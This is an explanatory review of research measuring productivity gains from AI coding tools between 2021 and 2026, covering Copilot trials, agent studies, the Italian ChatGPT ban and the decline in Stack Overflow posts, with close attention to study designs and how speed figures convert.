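# Measured productivity gains from AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, 2021 to 2026

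## The tools, the measures and the study designs

AI coding tools write, edit or explain source code using a large language model, an AI system trained on text and code to predict text. Since 2021, developers have used these tools in growing numbers, and economists and software researchers have tried to measure their uplift, the change in a developer's speed or output compared with working without the tool. Published estimates range from very large gains to a slowdown. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tools, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted and whom they compared.

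### Four kinds of tool

Inline completion, the first of these tools, proposes the next words or lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts the proposal or keeps typing. On 29 June 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, opened a limited preview of GitHub Copilot, which could suggest a single line or an entire function (GitHub, 2021). Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model built for code. GitHub put it on general sale on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022).

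With a chat assistant, the developer describes a problem in conversation, often pasting in some code, and copies the answer back into the program. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI’s latest fix for GPT-3* (2022) noted the same day that the chatbot could admit mistakes but still made things up. In the first sample conversation in OpenAI's launch post (2022), the user pastes in code that isn't working as expected, ChatGPT asks for context, and after another exchange it proposes a line to add. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, say chat moved into the code editor in September 2023, when Copilot and the editor Cursor added it. They leave chat assistants out of their comparison of tools because people use chatbots on many platforms and for much besides code.

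Interactive agents, which edit files and run code themselves while the developer watches, corrects and approves, arrived in early 2025. Anthropic previewed Claude Code on 24 February 2025, and Willison (2025) reported it that day in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. In a launch post with the same title, Anthropic said the tool could search a project, change files, and write and run tests while keeping the developer "in the loop at every step". Developers used it in the terminal, a text window for typing commands.

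An autonomous agent takes a task, works on it alone and returns a finished proposal. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (16 May 2025) describes an agent that runs each task in its own isolated cloud environment, usually for 1 to 30 minutes, and then submits its changes for review. (This Codex is different from OpenAI's 2021 model of the same name.) Three days later, GitHub launched a Copilot agent that developers could assign to a task much as they would a colleague.

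Codex and Claude Code each work in both of these ways. OpenAI released a terminal version of Codex in April 2025 and predicted in its May announcement that live pairing and delegation would converge. Anthropic added cloud sessions to Claude Code on 20 October 2025 (*Claude Code on the web*, 2025) and made them generally available on 23 September 2026. A developer can move a session between the terminal and the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. Researchers can therefore no longer tell from a product's name how anyone used it. Demirer and colleagues sort the output instead. They attribute work inside pull requests that an agent opened to the autonomous agent, and the rise in all other output to the interactive one.

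### From a line of code to a release

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps in a code change with a small fix to pandas, a popular Python library for handling data. Someone had reported that the library's correlation function sometimes returned values above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Such a report is called an "issue" and is the usual starting point for work on an open-source project.

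A developer who takes up an issue normally creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged, and edits lines in one or more files. The developer then saves these changes, with a description, as a commit. GitHub's guide recommends that each commit contain one complete, isolated change, so that the team can undo it without affecting anything else. This is only advice, and developers' habits differ, so researchers who count commits may get different totals for the same amount of work.

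The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the project. Automatic checks may run, and another developer reads the code, though some projects skip this review. In the pandas case, the proposed fix forced the results to stay between −1 and 1, and the reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same treatment. After any further edits, somebody merges the pull request into the main version and the issue closes. Most users get the fix only with the next release, which GitHub's *About releases* defines as a packaged version of the software for other people to use.

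Demirer and colleagues measure this route with a series of counts: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after lines of code takes some further effort in assembling, checking or deciding, so a tool that speeds up only the typing may increase releases much less than lines of code. This decline in the gain from earlier to later stages is called attenuation.

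### What researchers count

Some studies measure time on a task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from when a participant received the starting files to the first commit that passed all twelve tests. Becker and colleagues asked developers to report their own working time on each task, including any changes after review. Time is the cleanest measure as long as the task stays fixed, but it leaves out the reviewer's hours and doesn't show what a developer does with the time saved.

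Other studies measure the volume of output in lines, commits or pull requests per week. Researchers can collect these counts for many thousands of people without interrupting anyone. But Becker and colleagues point out that volume can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write wordier code that does the same job, or developers may split the same work into smaller pull requests. Demirer and colleagues respond that lines per commit did not fall in their data after developers adopted AI tools. This is some evidence against splitting, but it isn't decisive, because wordier code would raise lines per commit while smaller pieces of work would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out.

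Finished software, measured by releases, new apps or downloads, comes closest to what people outside the industry would call output, but it is rare. In Demirer and colleagues' sample for Copilot's code completion in 2022, the analysis of commits includes 14,026 adopters and the analysis of releases only 3,522, because a percentage change needs a starting value above zero. The estimate for releases therefore describes developers who were already releasing software. A count of releases also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new program.

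### How researchers compare

A randomised trial assigns the tool to people or tasks at random. Peng and colleagues randomised by person, giving 95 freelance programmers the same assignment, 45 with Copilot and 50 without. Because keenness for AI did not affect the split, the groups should differ, on average, only in the tool. But programmers vary enormously in speed, so a trial of that size gives an imprecise estimate, and a single set assignment is a poor guide to an ordinary working week. A company can instead randomise access among its own staff and count their output for months, which is far more realistic but lets the tasks vary.

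Becker and colleagues randomised by task. Their 16 developers listed real work they meant to do and forecast how long each item would take, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was available for it. They completed 246 tasks. Each developer worked both with and without AI, which removes most of the noise from differences between people, and AI could not affect how the tasks were defined because they were listed before the flip. The design misses effects beyond the single task, such as extra work for reviewers or projects that a developer would attempt only with AI. There can also be a selection effect, because developers choose whether to take part. If heavy users of AI stay away because they dislike working without it, the trial measures only everyone else.

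Sometimes an outside event, rather than a coin toss, determines who has access to a tool. Economists call this a natural experiment. For example, a government might block a chatbot while developers in the next country keep it. The block separates the two groups for reasons unrelated to any individual's skill or workload. Such a study can cover thousands of people at their normal work, none of whom volunteered to take part. But the researchers do not control the event. Some developers will get round the block, which pulls the estimate towards zero, and another shock may hit the same country in the same week. Also, taking a tool away from people who have come to depend on it is not quite the reverse of giving it to people who have never had it.

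Researchers usually analyze such an event with difference-in-differences. Suppose developers who gain a tool go from 10 commits a week to 14, while developers without it go from 8 to 9. The estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (9 − 8) = 3 commits a week. The subtraction removes the fixed gap between the groups and anything that affected both equally, such as a holiday. The result is the effect of the tool only if the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe. Researchers check that the groups moved in parallel beforehand, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

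An event study repeats the subtraction for each week around the date on which a developer adopts a tool. Demirer and colleagues estimate

$$Y^{T}_{it} - Y^{C}_{it} = \sum_{k=-11}^{30} \beta_k \cdot 1\{t - t^{*}_i = k\} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here Y<sup>T</sup> is adopter *i*'s output in week *t* divided by their average output before adoption, and Y<sup>C</sup> is the same quantity for a matched developer who did not adopt. The date of adoption is *t*\*, α is a constant for each matched pair, and ε is noise. Each β<sub>k</sub> is the extra output *k* weeks after adoption. The βs should stay near zero before adoption.

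The main danger is activity bias, which arises because people pick up new tools just when they are getting busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore require the matched developer to have opened a pull request on the corresponding day. They also use that developer's record from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 a person with no visible trace of AI use might well have been using it in private. As a result, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that raised output in the later year but not the earlier one.

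The researchers tested the method on two products that contain no AI. Commits jumped by 137% in the first week after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and by 413% after they adopted Docker, a system for packaging programs. The GitHub Pro increase soon disappeared, while Docker's settled at about 23%. Because the initial jumps faded, the researchers prefer their estimates for weeks 21 to 30. They treat the 23% as an upper bound on the remaining bias, since Docker may itself help developers. A bias of that size would matter far more for an estimated gain of a third than for a doubling of output.

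### Percentages and speed factors

Studies use "faster" for percentages that measure different things. The simplest way to compare them is to convert each to a speed factor, the time without the tool divided by the time with it. If *S* is the proportional change in time, the factor is 1/(1 + *S*).

Peng and colleagues recorded averages of 160.89 minutes without Copilot and 71.17 with it. That is 55.8% less time, or 2.26 times the speed, which means 126% more work per hour. They describe this as both "55.8% faster" and a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates the result. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% more time with AI, so speed fell to 1/1.19 = 0.84 of its level without AI, a 16% loss. They acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, not a change in time. Output gains convert directly to a factor. Demirer and colleagues put the gain in Cui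 and colleagues' company trials of Copilot at roughly 26% more output, which gives a factor of 1.26 if working hours stayed the same.

| Trial | Tool and period | Measure | Result | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot completion, May–June 2022 | Time on one set task | 55.8% less | 2.26 |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot completion, from 2022 | Volume of output | 26% more | 1.26 |
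| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February–June 2025 | Time on real tasks | 19% more | 0.84 |

Mixing the scales leads to errors even in careful work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by prompt, says the company trials "roughly halved" the early figure, but this compares a 26% gain in speed with a 55.8% cut in time. Measured as speed, the gain fell from 126% to 26%, about a fifth of its early value. Measured as time saved per unit of work, it fell from 55.8% to 21%, a little over a third of its early value. Paradis and colleagues' *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial inside Google, found developers about 21% faster with AI. They worked 1.27 times as fast if that figure is a cut in time, or 1.21 times as fast if it is a gain in speed.

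Even on one scale, the numbers are not directly comparable. The same developers could work 2.26 times as fast on a coding task and produce only 1.26 times as much overall. If they spent 37% of their week on work that Copilot speeds up as much as it did the set task, and the rest on meetings, reading and review at the old pace, their output would rise by 26%. The early estimate of 2.26 is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, from 21% to 89% less time, converts to between 1.27 and about 9 times the speed.

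Studies also differ in how they average gains across developers. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's own percentage change. In their example, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110. The average change is 55%, but the pair's combined output rises from 101 commits to 112, or 11%. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure because it divides by the pair's total instead of their mean.) A firm that wants to know how much more code it will get needs a measure closer to the change in combined output.

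The studies also differed in what "without the tool" meant. The control group in 2022 could use web search and the help site Stack Overflow, months before ChatGPT was released. In 2025 Becker and colleagues ruled out all generative AI for the comparison tasks, including Copilot-style completion, so their result compares a bundle of AI tools with none and does not isolate what agents added to completion. Their participants also had an average of five years' experience with the projects they worked on, whereas the 2022 freelancers were new to their toy web server. Because the people, the work, the measure and the baseline all changed along with the tools, the results of 2.26, 1.26 and 0.84 do not by themselves show a steady decline in the value of AI.

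## Inline completion in set tasks and company trials, 2021 to 2024

One of the earliest controlled comparisons found no clear gain from Copilot. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 people, all but one of them university students, do one short Python task with Copilot, then running on Codex, and another with IntelliSense. IntelliSense is the code editor's standard completion tool and suggests a single word or symbol at a time. Those who finished with Copilot took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average, about a minute less than with IntelliSense. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about half the time (p = 0.53).

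Individual times varied too widely for a study of this size to settle much. On the easiest task, deleting two columns from a data file, Copilot users took between 1 minute 18 seconds and more than 20 minutes. The Copilot average also leaves out five people who never finished, compared with two who failed with IntelliSense. Three of the five got stuck debugging faulty code from Copilot. Yet 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, often because it gave them a starting point, so liking a tool is weak evidence of working faster with it. Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), at LMU Munich, also set Python tasks for 24 programmers and did find significant gains, but they compared AI help with a web browser alone.

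### From a toy server to a task at Google

The best-known estimate came from a trial that ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022 and also used Codex. Peng and colleagues asked their 95 freelancers to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request as text and returns a correctly formatted reply without using a network. Participants started from a skeleton, could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. The task is close to ideal for a completion tool because it is self-contained, programmers have written many similar servers, and the tests show at once whether the code works. The trial did not assess the quality or security of the code.

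The 55.8% cut in time covers only the people who finished the task, 35 in each group. The success rate was about 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 25 higher. The four slowest finishers, all above 300 minutes, were in the control group, though the researchers say the result holds without them. Participants also estimated Copilot's effect on their productivity, and both groups answered 35% on average, even though the control group had seen only a one-minute video of the tool.

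*Sea Change in Software Development*, a 2023 paper on the economics of AI coding, built on the figure within a year. Four years and several generations of tools later, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) still lists it among the evidence that AI tools raise productivity.

Google's researchers based a harder test on the toy server. *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes a trial in which 96 Google engineers, 48 with AI and 48 without, had to build a service that records messages from a fictional product. They began in June or July 2024 with an unfamiliar set of changes, ten files and 474 lines long, and had to find their way around Google's internal systems, write code and update the tests. The AI group had three in-house features: completion, a tool that adjusted pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that turned a written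 instruction into an edit. The trial therefore measured somewhat more than inline completion, and its tools were two years newer than the freelancers'.

The AI group averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the control group's 114. The headline figure of 21% less time comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which keeps a few very slow people from dominating the result. Taking 21% less time means working 1.27 times as fast. By chance, 44% of the AI group coded at least five hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and these heavy coders were generally faster. When Paradis and colleagues adjusted for this imbalance, seniority and previous AI use, the estimate was 21%. When they adjusted only for familiarity with the programming language and the subject, it was 26%. The 95% interval around the 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it includes zero effect.

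### Offering Copilot to a whole workforce

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used data that could show whether faster coding leads to more finished work over several months, which a set task can't. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer had each chosen at random which developers would get Copilot first, and GitHub recorded how many pull requests each developer completed per week. The trials used the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which worked as an autocomplete.

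In all three companies, about 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot. Microsoft began its trial in September 2022, and only 8.5% of the developers it invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but in April Microsoft opened Copilot to the control group because people there had begun asking for it. Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot, and take-up passed 60%.

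Comparing users with non-users would bring back a selection effect, since keen developers choose to use Copilot. Comparing everyone who had an invitation with everyone who did not is fair, but it dilutes the effect, because most invited developers at Microsoft went on working as before. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random invitation as an "instrument", something that shifts use of the tool without otherwise affecting output. In its simplest form the calculation is

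$$\text{effect of using Copilot} = \frac{\text{difference in output, invited minus not invited}}{\text{difference in share using Copilot, invited minus not invited}}$$

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, an invitation to use Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%. The estimated effect of using it was 22%, which implies that the groups' rates of use differed by an average of about 18 percentage points (3.9 / 0.18 ≈ 22). The method assumes that the invitation changed output only by getting people to use Copilot. This is plausible for an email, but a little less so for Accenture's training and encouragement from managers. The estimate also applies only to developers who used Copilot because of the invitation. They may have had the most to gain from it, or may just have been more likely to read their email.

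Dividing by a small number magnifies the noise as well as the effect. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, was 3.8 points for the effect of the invitation and 22 points for the effect of use. For their preferred estimates, the researchers recovered some precision by giving more weight to weeks when take-up differed most between the two groups, such as those in March 2023. The intervals and weights below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

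| Company | Developers analyzed | Change in pull requests | 95% interval | Weight in combined figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% | |

The 26% figure comes mostly from Microsoft. The manufacturer employed 62% of the developers but adds little to the estimate, because it invited everyone within about six weeks and the late teams soon caught up. Pull requests are also an uneven measure, since only 37% of developer-weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture contained any.

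The combined figure also depends on analytical choices. Without the extra weight on high-contrast weeks, it falls to 19% with a standard error of 15, which is indistinguishable from zero. An earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned in April 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants, found 39% fewer pull requests with a standard error of 37. Nobody had properly recorded who used Copilot in that trial, so the researchers left it out of the main result. With it, the combined gain is 21%. An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison, which does not rely on the random invitation alone, gives 6% with a standard error of under 2. Cui and colleagues trust it less because developers chose when to adopt, but 6% is at the very bottom of the experimental interval. *Management Science* has since accepted the paper, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, with the estimate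 unchanged, and the abstract now includes the remark that "results vary across experiments". A later event study by Demirer and colleagues again examined Copilot as it was in 2022, with many more adopters but without random assignment.

In another workplace trial at Microsoft, reported in *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) asked engineers who had not used Copilot either to start using it for three weeks or to avoid AI. They compared each group's activity with the six weeks before. Of the 228 people who enrolled, 106 completed the study and followed its instructions. Excluding 42 who already used Copilot left 35 newcomers with it and 29 without. The researchers found no significant effect on pull requests, code changes or time spent coding, but the newcomers rated AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable than they had at the start.

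A three-week trial with 64 people could easily miss a gain of 26%. The diaries record days lost to planning, on-call duty and holidays, and AI users mentioned the tools in only 56% of their entries. Some of them also used Copilot's chat feature, so the trial didn't test completion alone. A quarter of the control group tried AI anyway, and a quarter of the Copilot group never did. Butler and colleagues excluded these people, so the remaining groups may differ in more than the tool, whereas the instrument method keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group.

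### Less managing, more coding

Neither kind of trial shows where the saved time goes. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examines this question among open-source maintainers, who run projects and handle other people's reports and proposals. In June 2022 GitHub began giving free Copilot to maintainers of its most important projects, using a secret ranking with a cut-off. The paper compares maintainers just above and below the cut-off, a design economists call regression discontinuity. These maintainers should be much alike, and they could not manipulate a ranking they did not know, so a jump in behavior at the cut-off points to an effect of free access.

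The sample was 50,032 maintainers, and the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 series of models. Those with free access shifted their activity towards coding (uploading commits, copying projects to build on them and opening pull requests) and away from project management, such as handling issues and reviewing other people's proposals. They also worked more on their own and explored more new projects. Hoffmann and colleagues report in their April 2025 revision that the results held under other methods and definitions. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a research brief on the study, presents this as a chance for open-source developers to spend more time on the work they prefer.

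But the study measured shares of activity, so the share of project management can fall even if maintainers handle as many issues and reviews as before. The average maintainer devoted 44% of recorded actions to coding and 37% to project management. If a maintainer with 100 actions split this way added 10 coding actions and changed nothing else, the share of project management would fall from 37% to 34%. The result is good evidence that the mix of work changed, but it doesn't establish that maintainers neglected anything or produced more overall. Take-up was also low, with only 16% of the maintainers using Copilot at all in the first year.

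### Task, people or chance

The usual explanation for the falling estimates is that Copilot helps most with simple, self-contained tasks. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a study in which the tool cut effort by about 70% on simple tasks and about 20% on complex ones. Butler and colleagues describe similar work by Pandey and colleagues, who found savings of 50% on documentation and autocompletion. Copilot struggled with large functions and complex tasks, so Pandey's team lowered its overall projection to between 33% and 36%. Google's smaller gain on a harder task fits this pattern. The Python study with IntelliSense fits less well, because Copilot brought no clear gain even on very short tasks. However, that study had only eight people for each combination of task and tool, so it is weak evidence.

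The task also matters because coding is only part of a developer's job. The freelance and company results would match if Copilot sped up 37% of the working week, but Butler and colleagues cite research in which developers spent only 21% of their time coding. At that share, with other work going no faster, coding at 2.26 times the old speed would raise output by 13%, and even instantaneous coding would raise it by only 27%. By this calculation, the 26% from the company trials, which people usually quote as the cautious estimate, looks rather high. Copilot may have helped with more than typing, as some diarists used it in place of web searches, or the true effect may lie nearer the bottom of the interval. The 27% limit would also be higher if developers spent the time they saved on more coding instead of spreading it across the whole job, which is consistent with the maintainers' shift towards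 coding.

The other common explanation for the trials' different results is that they sampled different people. Paradis and colleagues favor it, since they tested Google staff and the earlier trial had recruited freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, with more varied skills. This explanation requires some kinds of developer to gain much more than others. In the freelance trial, developers saved about 8 minutes less for each additional year of experience, though this falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimate that pull requests rose by 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones, but this difference is not statistically significant either (p = 0.13). The Google trial found larger gains for senior engineers, but the evidence for a difference is too weak (p = 0.71) to contradict the other two results.

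Novices probably gained more from early Copilot, but this can't explain the spread in results. Microsoft's junior developers alone would have a speed factor of about 1.4, far below the freelancers' 2.26. The freelancers weren't beginners either, as they had six years' experience on average.

Chance probably explains some of the drop from 2.26, in addition to the easier task. The freelance trial's confidence interval, converted to speed, starts at 1.27. Google's estimate is also 1.27 and the company trials' is 1.26, so the later results lie at the lower edge of that interval. Small trials that find a significant effect also tend to overstate it, because only a large estimate can reach significance when the data are so noisy.

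Commercial interest is harder to weigh. Three of the freelance trial's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, as did two of the company trials' six authors and two of the five on the maintainer study, which received funding from GitHub. Google employees tested Google's own tools and acknowledge the risk. But *Dear Diary* reported a null result even though three of its four authors were Microsoft employees, and a university team found the gains in Munich, so the findings don't simply reflect who employed the researchers. The overlap between the teams may matter more. Sida Peng of Microsoft co-wrote the freelance, company and maintainer studies, and Mert Demirer of MIT co-wrote the first two and the later event study. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran their own trials and that his team only analyzed the data. The team registered the trials on 7 October 2024, long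 after the last one ended, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't check the choice of pull requests as the main outcome against an earlier public plan.

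## Chat assistants and the natural experiments after ChatGPT's release

The company trials of Copilot could use records of who had used the tool, but chat leaves no such record on GitHub. A developer asks ChatGPT a question on OpenAI's site, copies or retypes part of the answer, and saves a commit that looks like any other. *Developers and generative AI* searched GitHub in January 2025 for commits, pull requests and issues that mentioned ChatGPT. The researchers had to read 728 mentions by hand to get a usable sample of 343. Such a search finds only developers who chose to mention the tool. Chat is also spread over many platforms, so most of the evidence on it comes from outside events that kept ChatGPT from some developers but not others.

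### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. Within three weeks of the announcement, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% on the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

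The study compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and the 50% fall applies only to releases. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Italy had roughly 960 such developers, so the fall amounts to about 23 fewer cases of a developer publishing a release on that Monday or Tuesday. The 95% interval for the 50% fall is 9% to 91%. Total activity, code uploads and pull requests did not change significantly, and developers without a listed organisation showed no effect on any measure.

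A release packages work that is already mostly finished, so two days without ChatGPT would have to disrupt the last steps to reduce releases. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers were busy getting around the ban. On the first working day, Google's index of Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. If that explanation is right, the fall in releases measures the effect of an interruption and is weak evidence of how much ChatGPT had been helping.

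Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this analysis with a larger one. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares the four working days from 3 April with the same days a week earlier. The main outcome is now whether a developer did any productive work on public projects on a given day. The probability of doing so did not change significantly for Italian developers as a whole.

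The new finding was that the ban's effects differed by experience. Among users who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of being active on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points during the ban from an average of 23.4%, an 8% increase that was significant only at the 10% level. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes, and the evidence for this is much stronger. Developers with older accounts were about as active as before but less likely to close an issue.

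Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT had been slowing down people who could not spot its mistakes. They cite research by Kabir and colleagues, who found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and reported that users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted people.

The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Neither found a significant change in total activity, and their headline results come from different outcomes in different subgroups. The 2023 paper split developers by organisation and looked at releases. The 2024 paper split them by account age, and its main results include no separate estimate for releases, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 50% figure. The papers' findings on experienced developers are also consistent, since the fall in releases came mainly from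 people with older profiles. But testing many outcomes in several subgroups will turn up some apparent effects by chance. The 2024 paper corrects for this, and the rise in accepted changes among newer users remains significant, as does the rise in activity under one of three definitions.

A third study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite result for beginners. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted the projects they created, their commits and their pull requests. During the ban, this total fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the more experienced groups.

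| Study | Comparison group | Period | All Italian developers | Newer accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two business days before and after | No significant change in activity; releases down about 50% among those with an organisation | No significant change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change in activity | Activity up 8% |
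| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to show the effects of losing a tool. But their largest weekly fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no decline. The choice of outcome measure may matter more, since a developer can make fewer commits and still be active every day. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions instead of active days, so this doesn't fully resolve the conflict either.

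The 6.4% estimate also depends on which weeks before the ban serve as the baseline. Relative to France and Portugal, Italian output was already falling before the ban, and was 6% to 7% higher eight and seven weeks beforehand than in the final week. These differences are not statistically significant, but they are as large as the estimated effect. Measured against only the last four weeks before the ban, the average fall is about 4%. The paper's claim that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing (code reviews, issue reports and discussions) by 9.6% is even weaker, because the figure comes from comparing the weeks before the ban with the weeks after it ended, and Italian developers had ChatGPT in both periods.

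### Workarounds and non-users

VPN use shrinks the estimated effect of the ban, but the time people spent setting up VPNs enlarges it, because that time counts as a loss from the ban. To check whether VPNs had hidden part of the effect, Bonabi and colleagues re-ran their analysis on the first week alone, when they assumed few people would have found a workaround, and got similar results. However, Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day, which undermines that assumption.

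Developers could also switch tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky say the chatbots Claude and Bard were still available, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had officially launched in Europe. Copilot was still available, and if Italians had switched to it, the ban should have reduced output less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using only those languages and by 8.5% in projects using none of them. Bonabi and colleagues consider the two figures similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is within the noise, but it is in the direction that switching would produce.

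The ban also fell just before Easter, so a holiday pattern specific to Italy could look like an effect of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran the same analysis on the week before Easter in 2022 and on an imaginary ban one week before the real one. They found no effect in either case, so such a pattern is unlikely to explain their results.

A bigger difficulty is that every estimate averages over all active GitHub users, including those who had never used ChatGPT. Nobody recorded how many Italian developers used it in March 2023. If a quarter did, a 6.4% overall fall in activity would mean a fall of about 26% among ChatGPT users; if half did, about 13%. Kreitmeir and Raschky's null result has an interval from about 4% less activity to 9% more, which would still be consistent with a 15% loss among ChatGPT users if they made up a quarter of developers.

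### Countries with and without access

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, which allows a larger comparison. In *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development*, Quispe and Grijalba (2024) use GitHub's quarterly totals to compare 120 countries that had access with 27 that did not. Their main measure is the number of pushes per 100,000 people, where a push is an upload of one or more commits.

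Countries without access are unlikely to resemble the rest, so an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison would be hard to believe. The researchers' preferred remedy is a "synthetic" version, which weights the comparison countries and the earlier quarters:

$$\hat\tau = \Big(\bar Y_{\text{access}}^{\text{after}} - \sum_t \lambda_t \bar Y_{\text{access},t}\Big) - \sum_i \omega_i \Big(\bar Y_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_t \lambda_t Y_{it}\Big)$$

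Here *Y* is pushes per 100,000 people, *i* runs over the countries without access, and *t* runs over the quarters before ChatGPT. The country weights ω make the comparison group's trend parallel to the access group's before the launch. The time weights λ are larger for the pre-launch quarters that best predict later pushes in the comparison countries. Each set of weights sums to one, and with equal weights the formula becomes ordinary difference-in-differences.

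By this method, access to ChatGPT added 646 pushes per 100,000 people to a baseline average of 742, an increase of 87%. This is more than three times the 26% increase that the company trials found among people who actually used Copilot. The method found no significant change in the number of projects or developers.

An effect of that size across whole countries, including all their non-users, is not credible. The same method gives an increase in developers using Rust, a fast-growing programming language, of more than four times the baseline level. A likely reason is that the researchers measured absolute numbers. If pushes were growing by the same percentage everywhere, countries with many developers would still add far more pushes, and the gap would widen even without ChatGPT. Some of the countries without access also had other problems, such as war and sanctions in Russia. The study period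 is unclear too, because the paper describes data up to early 2023, but its 2,352 observations equal 16 quarters for 147 countries, which would run to the end of that year. The study is weak evidence that output rose at all, and its 87% estimate is not a usable measure of uplift.

### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions for others to answer, offers much better evidence that developers were using ChatGPT. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on a Russian and a Chinese programming forum, whose users had trouble getting ChatGPT, and on two mathematics forums, where the free version of ChatGPT was little use at the time.

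Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% relative to the comparison sites over the six months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 5% to 24%. The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. The comparison matters because Stack Overflow had for years been losing about 7,000 weekly posts each year. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) has no comparison group, so the 22% drop in answers it reports after ChatGPT's release includes this older decline. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider their 25% a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites must have turned to ChatGPT too. The result also holds without the Russian and Chinese sites, so it doesn't depend on how many people there could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Still, Stack Overflow was the only treated site, and no statistical test can fully separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only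 Stack Overflow that winter.

Posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training material, which supports the link between ChatGPT and the decline. Both new and experienced users posted less. Posts fell by a little over a fifth among people with 1 to 10 earlier contributions and among those with 11 to 100, and by about 15% among experts.

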